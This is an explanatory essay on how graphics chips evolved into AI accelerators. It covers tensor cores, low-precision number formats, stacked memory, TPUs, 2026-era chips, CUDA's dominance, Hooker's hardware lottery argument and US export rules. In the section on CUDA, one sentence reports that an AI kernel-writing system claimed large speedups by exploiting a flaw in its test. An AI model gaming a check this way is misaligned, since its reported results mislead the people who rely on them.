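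The match between the tensor core's 4×4 format and the 4×4 matrix of the vertex transform is almost certainly a coincidence. This is an inference from how the unit works, because Nvidia doesn't explain the choice of four in its description. Graphics needs four rows because space has three dimensions and programmers add w as a fourth coordinate. In a tensor core, four is only the size of the tile, and engineers can change it. Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, doubles the length of the sums that a core can process per cycle. Volta's tensor cores would also have been poor at drawing. They could transform four vertices per cycle, but a 16-bit floating-point number above 1,024 can represent only whole numbers, so everything on the right-hand side of a 1,920-pixel-wide screen would snap to the nearest pixel.

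The tensor core sits inside a multiprocessor that Nvidia first built to run graphics shaders, and it takes its instructions from groups of threads called warps. Nvidia added this fixed unit to a chip it had spent a decade making programmable, repeating the cycle that Myer and Sutherland called the wheel of reincarnation.

### A gradient that vanishes in 16 bits

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some bits for its scale and some for its digits. Shorter formats save on both:

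| Format | Bits for scale | Bits for digits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |
| 8-bit (one of two common kinds) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and half the time to fetch, and its multiplier takes much less silicon. But the smallest positive number in the 16-bit format is about 0.00000006, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The backward pass produces gradients, which measure each weight's effect on the error, and many of them are so tiny that they become zero and don't change the weight.

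Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, describe a method that staff at Baidu and Nvidia developed. It uses 16-bit numbers for most of the work and 32-bit numbers where the small ones would do damage:

1. The program keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and rounds a second copy to 16 bits.
2. It runs the forward pass with the 16-bit copy and measures the error.
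3. It multiplies the error by a constant, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. Every gradient is proportional to the error, so they all come out 1,024 times as large.
4. It converts the gradients to 32 bits, divides them by 1,024 and uses them to adjust the master copy.

Here is a gradient of 0.00000001, first without the scaling and then with it:

```
stored in 16 bits directly:          0

multiplied by 1,024:                 0.00001024
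stored in 16 bits:                   0.00001025
divided by 1,024 in 32 bits:         0.00000001001
```

Scaling recovers the gradient with an error of about 0.1 per cent. The constant can't be too large. If it is 1,024, any gradient above 64 exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504 when scaled and turns into infinity. Current software adjusts the constant automatically. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), it raises the constant after a run of steps without infinities and lowers it as soon as one appears.

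The master copy keeps small adjustments to the weights from being rounded away, as they were on the Radeon X800 in 2005. Adding 0.0001 to a 16-bit weight of 1, for example, leaves it unchanged. When Narang and colleagues adjusted 16-bit weights directly, a network for Mandarin speech lost 80 per cent of its accuracy relative to 32-bit training, but it matched the 32-bit result when they used the master copy.

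Long sums also need 32 bits. Suppose a program adds up 4,096 products, each equal to 1. In 16 bits the total stops growing at 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050, and 2,049 rounds back down. The tensor core therefore multiplies 16-bit numbers but can keep the running total in 32 bits.

With these precautions, six image networks, including AlexNet, were within 0.3 percentage points of their 32-bit accuracy. None of the six needed scaling. The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without it, but with a constant of 8 it scored 77.1 per cent, compared with 76.9 in 32 bits. Some networks need a much larger constant. In an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in the first layer became zero without scaling, more than a third were still zero with a constant of 65,536, and it took a constant of 268 million to keep every gradient from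 becoming zero.

Many developers now avoid the issue with bfloat16, a format that has the same range as 32-bit numbers but only about two or three decimal digits of precision. Training tolerates such coarse numbers because each batch is a random sample of the examples, so its gradients are only estimates, and because rounding errors in both directions largely cancel over thousands of steps. Errors that always fall in the same direction, such as small gradients that become zero, are more harmful because they don't cancel.

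### Eight bits and four

A 4-bit number has only sixteen patterns. In the usual format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the same numbers with a minus sign. These values are useless for weights like 0.012, so the chip stores a shared scale for each small block of numbers. With a scale of 0.01, four weights come out like this:

| Original weight | 0.012 | 0.031 | −0.058 | 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
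| Divided by the scale | 1.2 | 3.1 | −5.8 | 0.45 |
| Nearest 4-bit value | 1 | 3 | −6 | 0.5 |
| Weight the chip uses | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.005 |

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits. AMD's chips support MXFP4, an industry standard with one scale for every 32 numbers.

Google has also added 4-bit arithmetic to its newest chips. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that it doubles the speed of matrix products, saves energy on moving data and lets larger layers fit in the chip's own memory. In "4-bit training", some numbers always have more than four bits. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that some functions don't suit the 4-bit format, so a chip still has to handle a mixture of sizes efficiently. Manufacturers' advertised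 peak speeds for 4-bit training also don't show whether a model trained this way is as good as one trained with 8 or 16 bits.

### Stacked memory

Faster multipliers are useful only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. In 2015 AMD put a new kind of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a game card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, and Nvidia used it in the P100 a year later. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, with connections running vertically through the stack. The stacks sit beside the processor in the same package, and over such a short distance engineers can fit far more wires than on a circuit board.

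The wires account for most of the gain. AMD's newest AI chip, the MI455X, has 12 stacks with 2,048 data wires each, according to Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*. Compared with the GTX 580, it has 64 times as many wires, while each wire carries less than twice as much data:

```
GTX 580:     384 wires × 4.0 billion bits a second =    192 gigabytes a second
MI455X:   24,576 wires × 7.6 billion bits a second = 23,300 gigabytes a second
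```

Memory matters most when a finished language model writes text, because it produces one word fragment at a time and has to go through its weights again for each one. Suppose that a model has 100 billion weights of 4 bits, or 50 gigabytes, and runs on one Rubin GPU for a single user:

```
reading the weights, at 19.2 terabytes a second:           2.6 milliseconds
200 billion operations, at 35,000 trillion a second:       0.006 milliseconds
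```

The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving many users together helps, since they can share each reading of the weights. But the chip also has to store and reread intermediate results for each user's text, and these grow as the text gets longer. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* calls this phase "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

### Links between chips

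The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory and would take too long to train on one, so they are trained on many GPUs that must exchange data. In 2013 the Stanford group that trained networks on game cards would have needed eight seconds to send a gigabyte of weight changes over ordinary Ethernet. Nvidia's NVLink, which also arrived with the P100, now moves a gigabyte between two GPUs in less than a millisecond. It connects the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack, so programs can treat the rack almost as one large GPU. AMD's equivalent, Helios, also connects 72 GPUs, compared with 8 in AMD's previous system.

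The pattern of the links matters too, especially for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word fragment to only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other. Google had long arranged its chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so that the last chip in a row is next to the first. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest destination is half of each dimension away:

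```
8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 steps
```

The grid works well for conventional training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. For a new chip that mainly runs models, Google switched to groups of fully connected chips, with direct optical links between the groups. In this layout, which Google calls Boardfly, data needs at most seven steps to travel between any two chips, for the same number of chips as in the grid.

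### Google's grid of multipliers

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, was not developed from graphics hardware. Google began using the first version in its data centres in 2015. The core of the chip is a grid of multipliers called a systolic array. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson of Carnegie Mellon University described such arrays in the late 1970s, and Mead and Conway's textbook on chip design included a section by them. The TPU is therefore connected to Clark's Geometry Engine through chip design rather than computer graphics.

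In the first TPU, each multiplier holds one weight. Inputs move through the grid from left to right, and partial sums move from top to bottom. Take a grid of two by two, with the weights 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the inputs 5 and 7:

1. In the first cycle, 5 enters the top left multiplier, which calculates 5 × 2 = 10 and passes the 10 down.
2. In the second cycle, 5 moves to the top right, which calculates 5 × 1 = 5. Meanwhile 7 enters at the bottom left, which calculates 7 × 3 + 10 = 31. This is the first output.
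3. In the third cycle, 7 moves to the bottom right, which calculates 7 × 4 + 5 = 33, the second output.

The next example can follow one cycle behind, so all the multipliers are soon in use. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the array reads data once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units without going back to memory. The first TPU had 256 × 256 multipliers, so it used each input 256 times.

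*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google, compared Google's TPU with an Intel server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six neural networks typical of Google's work. On average the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt.

This comparison shows the benefit of specialisation but does not isolate the effect of the grid. The TPU multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, while the K80 used 32-bit floating-point numbers and had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Google's services also had to answer within milliseconds, so the GPU could not wait to collect large batches. The first TPU could only run networks that other machines had trained. Slow memory also limited its speed, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that it would have been about three times as fast with the K80's memory.

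The dedicated neural chips of the 1990s had also beaten general hardware by wide margins, but none of them caught on. Google could avoid this outcome because it used its chips itself and had enough work to keep them busy and enough engineers to write the software. Later TPUs could train networks and used floating-point numbers and stacked memory, while Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs. The two designs have become much more alike, which suggests that neural networks now influence chip design more than the chips' origins do.

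### The chips of late 2026

Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU is Rubin. Ian Buck, who developed Brook at Stanford and is now a vice president at Nvidia, said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). At 72 GPUs per rack, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month. AMD launched the MI455X in July, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, announced full-scale production of the Helios rack, according to ServerNews (2026). In November AMD added the MI450X, a version with less memory. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the rack's throughput stays the same.

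Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models, and later added two more. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four as "coming soon", and the newest TPU generally available to its customers was the seventh-generation Ironwood.

| | Rubin | MI455X | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second, in thousands of trillions | 35 | 40.3 | none | 12.6 | 10.1 |
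| 8-bit operations a second, in thousands of trillions | 17.5 | 20.1 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Stacked memory, gigabytes | 288 | 432 | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 19.2 | 23.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Most chips in one linked group | 72 | 72 | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

These are the manufacturers' theoretical peaks. Nvidia often advertises 50 instead of 35 for Rubin, but the higher figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Rubin's memory speed is also uncertain. Nvidia's architecture article from July gives up to 22 terabytes a second, while its product page gave 19.2 in October.

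On paper, AMD's chip is somewhat faster than Nvidia's and has 50% more memory. Each of Google's chips is much slower, but Google connects thousands of them. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* notes that the 8t uses an older type of stacked memory and runs it more slowly than Ironwood does, apparently to save money. The 8i can do a fifth less arithmetic than the 8t but has a third more memory and three times as much storage on the chip, because running models depends more on memory than training does.

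### From the GTX 580 to Rubin

The GTX 580, the game card used to train AlexNet, had 512 processors and a peak of 1.58 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Rubin's 4-bit peak is about 22,000 times as high. Training AlexNet took two GTX 580s five and a half days. At its peak rate, Rubin could do the same number of operations in 13 seconds, though it would take longer in practice.

Nvidia's product page gives Rubin's speed in several formats, which makes it possible to split up the gain. Rubin's ordinary processors do 130 trillion 32-bit operations a second, 82 times as many as the GTX 580's. The chip has about three times the area: it consists of two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that factories can print, or roughly 800 square millimetres, while the GTX 580's chip measured 520. That leaves a factor of about 27 for smaller and faster transistors and other improvements in the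 ordinary circuits. With TF32, a format that takes 32 bits of storage but drops some of the digits before multiplying, the matrix units do 2,000 trillion operations a second. Going from there to 4 bits gives the rest:

| Cause | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip size | 520 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 3.1 |
| Manufacturing and ordinary circuits | – | – | 27 |
| Matrix units | 130 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 15 |
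| Number size | 2,000 trillion | 35,000 trillion | 17.5 |
| Together | 1.58 trillion | 35,000 trillion | 22,000 |

The table probably overstates the gain from matrix units. TF32 multiplies 11 binary digits instead of 24, and the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so as much as a factor of five in the third row may come from using shorter numbers. Either way, most of the gain comes from changes that suit neural networks and do little for other programs. Scientists who need 64-bit numbers have gained nothing lately. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, Rubin does 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second, slightly fewer than Nvidia's chips of four years earlier, although software can imitate the format on the tensor cores at higher speed.

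Memory speed rose only about a hundredfold over the same period. To keep its processors busy, the GTX 580 had to perform about 16 multiply-adds for each 32-bit number it fetched from memory, while Rubin has to perform more than 450 for each 4-bit number.

### Which graphics units remain

Data-centre GPUs still contain a good deal of graphics hardware, some of it under its old name:

| Part | Job in graphics | In data-centre GPUs |
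|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessors and warps | Run shaders | Run all programs and feed the tensor cores |
| Graphics Processor Clusters and GigaThread Engine | Group the multiprocessors and hand out work | The same, in Rubin |
| Special function units | Calculate sines and square roots | Calculate exponentials for language models |
| Texture units | Look up colours in images | Four per multiprocessor in Nvidia's H100 |
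| Circuits that turn triangles into pixels | Rasterization | A small remnant in the H100, none in AMD's AI chips |
| Video decoder | Play films | Unpacks video for AI programs |
| Display outputs | Drive a screen | Gone |

Nvidia said in 2022 that only two of the H100's 66 pairs of multiprocessors could run vertex and pixel shaders. AMD had already gone further in 2020, when it split its data-centre chips from its game chips and removed the circuits for rasterization, blending and display from the data-centre chips. Nvidia's article on Rubin mentions neither texture units nor rasterization, so readers can't tell from it how much of either is left.

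The special function units have become more important than they were in games. A language model scores each word fragment against earlier ones and uses exponentials to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. As the tensor cores got faster, this step became a bottleneck, so Nvidia made Rubin's multiprocessors calculate 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as those of its predecessor, Blackwell. AMD has moved back towards its game chips in one respect. Cozma and colleagues found that the MI455X processes threads in groups of 32, as AMD's recent game cards do, instead of the groups of 64 used by its previous AI chips.

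The number of multiprocessors in a GPU grew about tenfold from the GTX 580, which had 16, to Blackwell, which has 160. The Blackwell figure comes from a Korean blog post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, and matches Nvidia's 2025 description of Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell. Dally and Hanrahan's 2026 article on the history of GPU computing gives 384 for the B200, a Blackwell chip, which would make the increase 24-fold. Nvidia's documents contradict that number, and even the newer Rubin has only 224.

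## The AI hardware base in 2026 and what graphics left in it

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that $107.6 billion of this, or 93 per cent, came from data centres. Everything else Nvidia sells, including game cards, brought in $8.2 billion. In early 2008, by contrast, nearly all buyers of its CUDA-capable GPUs had wanted them for graphics.

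Nvidia last reported gaming revenue separately for the quarter to 25 January 2026, according to Our World in Data (2026), and now combines it with revenue from workstations, cars, robots and other devices under the name Edge Computing. In the autumn quarter of 2025, gaming brought in $4.3 billion, about three quarters of the revenue the new category would have had. Edge Computing has grown by 42 per cent since then. If gaming grew at the same rate, it now brings in about $6.1 billion, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. It may well have grown more slowly, because Wccftech reports that workstations drove the growth in the quarter to April while demand for consumer PCs weakened.

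### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the world's AI computing capacity by adding up sales of the main AI chips and converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The total was above 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City. Nvidia's chips provided somewhat over 60 per cent of the capacity. Google's and Amazon's made up most of the rest, and AMD and Huawei had much smaller shares.

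These shares are rough. Most companies don't publish their chip sales, so the group estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from revenue. Its data also start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, which makes Nvidia's early dominance look more complete than it was.

Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its heavy use of its own TPUs, which didn't develop from graphics hardware. Most of the world's capacity still consists of GPUs. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

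### Game cards in 2026

People who buy graphics cards for games now compete with data centres for parts. The same few manufacturers make the memory for game cards and the stacked memory for AI chips, and advanced chip factories serve both markets. Nvidia has been reserving supplies, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

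Graphics card prices rose sharply in 2026. In July, *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* (Saleem, 2026) reported increases of up to 30 per cent and empty shop shelves. One manufacturer's RTX 5080 cards went from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan in China, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that by the fourth quarter, card prices had risen by 35 per cent in three months. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest game card, launched at $1,999 in January 2025 and was selling for more than $4,000 by mid-2026, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI*.

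In *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, Bendle (2026) attributes much of the increase to the cost of video memory. In August, a leading card manufacturer warned that the GPUs themselves would also be scarce for the rest of the year (James, 2026, *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder*).

In 2005, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard recommended graphics cards to researchers partly because even a high-end one cost at most $500, and Krizhevsky's two cards of 2012 weren't much more expensive. A student who wants to repeat that kind of experiment on the best game cards now needs about $8,000. Renting a data-centre GPU by the hour is often cheaper, but the student still depends on the same market that drove up the price of the cards.

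### Why people stay with CUDA

A company that wants to replace its Nvidia chips has to replace the software too. CUDA itself is a small addition to C, and AMD copied most of it years ago. The work that people have built on CUDA since 2006 is harder to copy.

Much of that work is in libraries and tuned kernels. On the GeForce 8800 generation, Nvidia's library multiplied matrices more than four times as fast as a hand-written tiled program. Gaps of this size can easily outweigh differences between chips. Take the 4-bit peaks of Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, and suppose that Nvidia's kernels reach 65 per cent of the peak and AMD's reach 50:

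```
Rubin:   35.0 × 0.65 = 22.8 thousand trillion operations a second
MI455X:  40.3 × 0.50 = 20.2 thousand trillion operations a second
```

The chip that is 15 per cent faster on paper is 11 per cent slower in use.

Experienced programmers matter for the same reason. Universities have taught CUDA since 2007, so employers can hire people who can find the slow step in a CUDA program, and most of the problems they have are already answered online. Someone who moves to a less common chip may be the first to run into a fault.

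But tuned kernels go out of date quickly, even on Nvidia's own chips. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a language model compares each word fragment with earlier ones. Its second version reached only about 35 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A third version, from July 2024, reached up to 75 per cent by using features introduced with the H100 two years earlier. Programmers therefore have to redo much of this work for every generation of chips, so a competitor only has to keep up with the newest kernels rather than recreate twenty years of them.

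Most researchers also never write CUDA. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which select a kernel for the installed chip when a program multiplies matrices. OpenAI released Triton in 2021 for those who need to write their own kernels. A Triton programmer describes the operations on a tile of numbers, and the compiler handles the threads and shared memory. The same source code can run on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, though the best settings often differ. Google's XLA compiler does a similar job for TPUs.

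AI systems can now also write or tune kernels, which may weaken CUDA's hold more than any portable language does. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to cut matrices into tiles on TPUs, which made one important kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1 per cent. The same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones, but users found that its system had exploited a flaw in the test. Kernels are still a good task for AI if the test is sound, because a program can check the answer and measure the time automatically.

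### Models trained on other chips

Not every large language model depends on GPUs, contrary to Peddie's (2026) claim in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*. Google trains its Gemini models, which are among the strongest in the world, on TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists further examples among proprietary models, including Amazon's Nova Pro, trained on Trainium and Nvidia chips, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Chinese model trained on Huawei and Nvidia chips.

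A full count isn't possible, because the hardware is public for only 38 per cent of the closed models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. (Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to download, may not remain a neutral observer, since Nvidia has announced an agreement to buy it.)

All of these companies are very large or work closely with a chip designer. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, was $60.1 billion in the latest quarter. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses brought in $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Hyperscaler revenue rose by about 70 per cent, calculated from these figures and the growth of the whole segment. Nvidia's sales therefore grew faster among customers that mostly can't design their own chips, but hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon also bought far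 more than before. A company can leave CUDA if it has enough engineers and enough work for the new chips, but so far the companies that can leave have mostly added other chips while continuing to use Nvidia's.

### The hardware lottery

Once a chip and its software make some calculations cheap, they may also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker was a researcher at Google at the time. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

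1. An idea in computing needs several things to go right at once, and one missing piece is enough to sink it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s, but he couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and other people had to rediscover his ideas a century later.
2. Researchers can rarely change the hardware. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so they work with whatever exists.
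3. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had convolutional layers and the backward pass by 1989, but CPUs ran them badly. Then what she calls a "hardware fluke" gave them the GPU.
4. Manufacturers now build chips specifically for neural networks, because these have paying users and a chip only makes money if its use lasts more than about three years. This makes other ideas more expensive to try by comparison.
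5. Nobody knows whether today's neural networks are the best approach. The brain learns from far fewer examples and uses about as much energy as an electric shaver. Researchers may therefore be neglecting something better, and it should be cheaper for them to test unusual combinations of hardware, software and algorithms.

The history in this argument is weaker than the rest. Hooker says the slow connection between processor and memory made CPUs "terribly ill-suited" to matrix multiplication. But slow memory limits matrix multiplication less than almost any other calculation, and the CPU in Intel's 2010 test multiplied matrices at more than 90 per cent of its theoretical peak. She also writes that four GPUs repeated the work Google had done with 16,000 CPU cores, but Coates and colleagues needed twelve GPUs to do this.

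Limited hardware held neural networks back, but so did the scarcity of large datasets and the fashion for support vector machines. This broadly fits Hooker's first premise, but it means the lack of GPUs can't account for the whole delay. "Fluke" is also only half right, because although game sales funded programmable chips that weren't designed with neural networks in mind, Buck's group at Stanford spent years deliberately turning those chips into general computers.

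### Ideas that GPUs run badly

Hooker's evidence on specialised chips is stronger. One of her examples is the capsule network, a rival to the convolutional network designed to track how the parts of an object relate to each other. It replaces single neurons with small groups and repeatedly adjusts where each group sends its results, based on how well those results agree. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that these steps ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built for a few large matrix products. Hooker accepts that capsule networks might have failed anyway, but researchers learn much less about an idea when each experiment takes ten times as long.

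Her other example is pruning, where the size of the problem is easy to calculate. A trained network can often do without most of its weights. Suppose that a program sets 90 per cent of them to zero, scattered at random. In principle the remaining calculation is a tenth of the original one. But a tensor core multiplies 4×4 blocks, and it could skip a block only if all 16 weights in it were zero:

```
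chance that one weight is zero:          0.9
chance that all 16 in a block are zero:  0.9^16 = 0.185
```

The chip would save 19 per cent of the work instead of 90 per cent, and with the larger blocks that real programs use, it would save almost nothing. A CPU can store the remaining weights as a list and calculate only with those, but CPUs are slower to begin with.

Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips would correct this, but they did so only in part. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, however many weights the program has removed. Researchers have had more success by adapting the idea of skipping weights to the chip. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused for any given word fragment, but it skips entire sub-networks, and the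 ones it uses are made of ordinary dense matrices.

### Did the transformer win the lottery?

The most important test of Hooker's idea is the transformer, which she doesn't discuss. Google researchers introduced this design, now used in nearly all large language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It mainly replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a list of numbers that represents everything so far, so they can't process word 500 until they have processed word 499. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, because the whole text is already available.

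Take a batch of 32 texts with 1,000 words each and a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights. For the part of a recurrent network that depends on the previous word, the comparison is:

| | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Words in one matrix product | 32 | 32,000 |
| Products that have to wait for one another | 1,000 | 1 |
| Multiply-adds per number moved | 30 | 492 |

An H100 needs to perform about 300 multiply-adds for each number it reads from memory to stay busy. The transformer comfortably exceeds this, while the recurrent network leaves about nine tenths of the chip idle unless programmers keep the weights on the chip between words. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, emphasised this advantage and reported that its best translation model took three and a half days to train on eight P100 GPUs.

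The hardware helped the transformer a great deal, but a lottery win in Hooker's sense also requires that the idea wasn't better than the alternatives, which is much less clear. A recurrent network has to compress a long text into a fixed-length list of numbers, so it tends to lose details from the beginning, while a transformer can access any earlier word directly. The transformer would probably have been the better model for many tasks even on hardware that ran both equally well.

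The transformer also runs badly on GPUs when it generates text, because it produces one word fragment at a time, like a recurrent network. Researchers kept using it, while manufacturers added faster memory and Google designed a separate TPU for running models. This supports an argument in an essay on the history of language research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) accepts that hardware guides research but points out that researchers can guide hardware too, for example by writing software for features that few people use yet, which creates a market for them. Influencing hardware is easier when an idea already has millions of users, which is Hooker's point about commercial demand.

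*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which starts with a rough or partly hidden passage and improves all of it over several rounds. However, text diffusion works on many words at once, so it uses each weight many times per fetch. In this respect it suits the GPU better than a transformer that writes word by word. Many text diffusion models are also built from transformer layers. If they remain rare, the extra rounds and the years of work already invested in writing word by word seem more likely reasons than the chips.

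### Would another route have led to the same machines?

The most serious objection to the hardware lottery argument is that matrix multiplication suits every modern chip, not only those derived from graphics hardware. Moving numbers takes more time and energy than multiplying them on all of these chips, so large matrix products would have had an advantage even if gaming graphics cards had never existed.

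Google's TPU came from a different tradition and also ended up as a matrix multiplier, but it is weak evidence for this because Google designed it after neural networks had succeeded on GPUs. The neural chips ETANN, ANNA and CNAPS, from around 1990, are better evidence because they had nothing to do with graphics and were all built to calculate weighted sums. Scientists had also been tuning matrix routines for ordinary computers, and ranking supercomputers by how fast they solved large systems of equations, long before anybody trained a network on a GPU.

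AI hardware would therefore probably have ended up with matrix units and fast memory in any case. The lottery argument is more convincing about timing and smaller choices. Without game cards, somebody would have had to pay for fast parallel chips before there was evidence that neural networks justified the expense, and the companies that tried in the 1990s failed. Chips also influence the details of networks. The first tensor cores, for example, gave researchers a good reason, unrelated to the task, to choose layer sizes that suited the chip.

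### Game cards under the export rules

The shared design makes export rules hard to write. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, but it hasn't wanted to ban ordinary game cards. A rule that simply named the technology would cover both, because AI chips and game cards contain the same kind of multiprocessors. Nvidia has also put tensor cores in its game cards since 2018 to help turn low-resolution pictures into sharper ones.

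Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed its software licence to forbid the use of its consumer cards in data centres, with an exception for cryptocurrency (Morris, 2018). Nvidia said the cards weren't designed for the heat and constant load, but it also had an obvious interest in selling its more expensive chips for the purpose. Because the consumer cards could do the work, Nvidia needed a contract to separate the two markets.

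The US Commerce Department uses a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. The RTX 4090, a game card from 2022, does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

```
661 × 8 = about 5,285
```

Using numbers with fewer bits doesn't usually change the score much, because a chip that handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both.

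The first rule, from October 2022, applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Game cards don't have such fast links because a player needs only one card, so the RTX 4090 remained legal despite its score. But the rule also let Nvidia keep selling AI chips to China by slowing their links, as it did with the A800, a version of its A100.

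The government then dropped the condition about links. From 17 November 2023, according to Walton, any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, and the government would normally refuse one. The RTX 4090 was now over the limit, along with the A800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* compares with the original:

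| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090D |
|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessors | 128 | 114 |
| Tensor cores | 512 | 456 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 24 | 24 |
| Score | 5,285 | 4,707 |
| Legal to sell in China without a licence | No | Yes |

The new card was about 10 per cent slower than the original in AI work and 5 per cent slower in games. Nvidia didn't lock its clock speed, so users could make up the difference by running it about 12 per cent faster. The limit removed very little computing power from each card, but it set a ceiling for later, faster ones.

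For weaker chips, the 2023 rule depends on purpose. A chip that scores between 1,600 and 4,800 can still need a licence if it packs a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could combine many such chips. The government exempted chips below 4,800 that aren't meant for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the same score, 1,936, for the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a game card with the same chip design. Nvidia needs a licence to ship the L4 to China but not the RTX 4070 Ti, which is probably faster in practice because it may use several times as much power.

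Manufacturers also kept designing AI chips to fit the export rules. According to SemiAnalysis, they had legally shipped more than a million of these chips to China by early 2025, including Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308X. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries.

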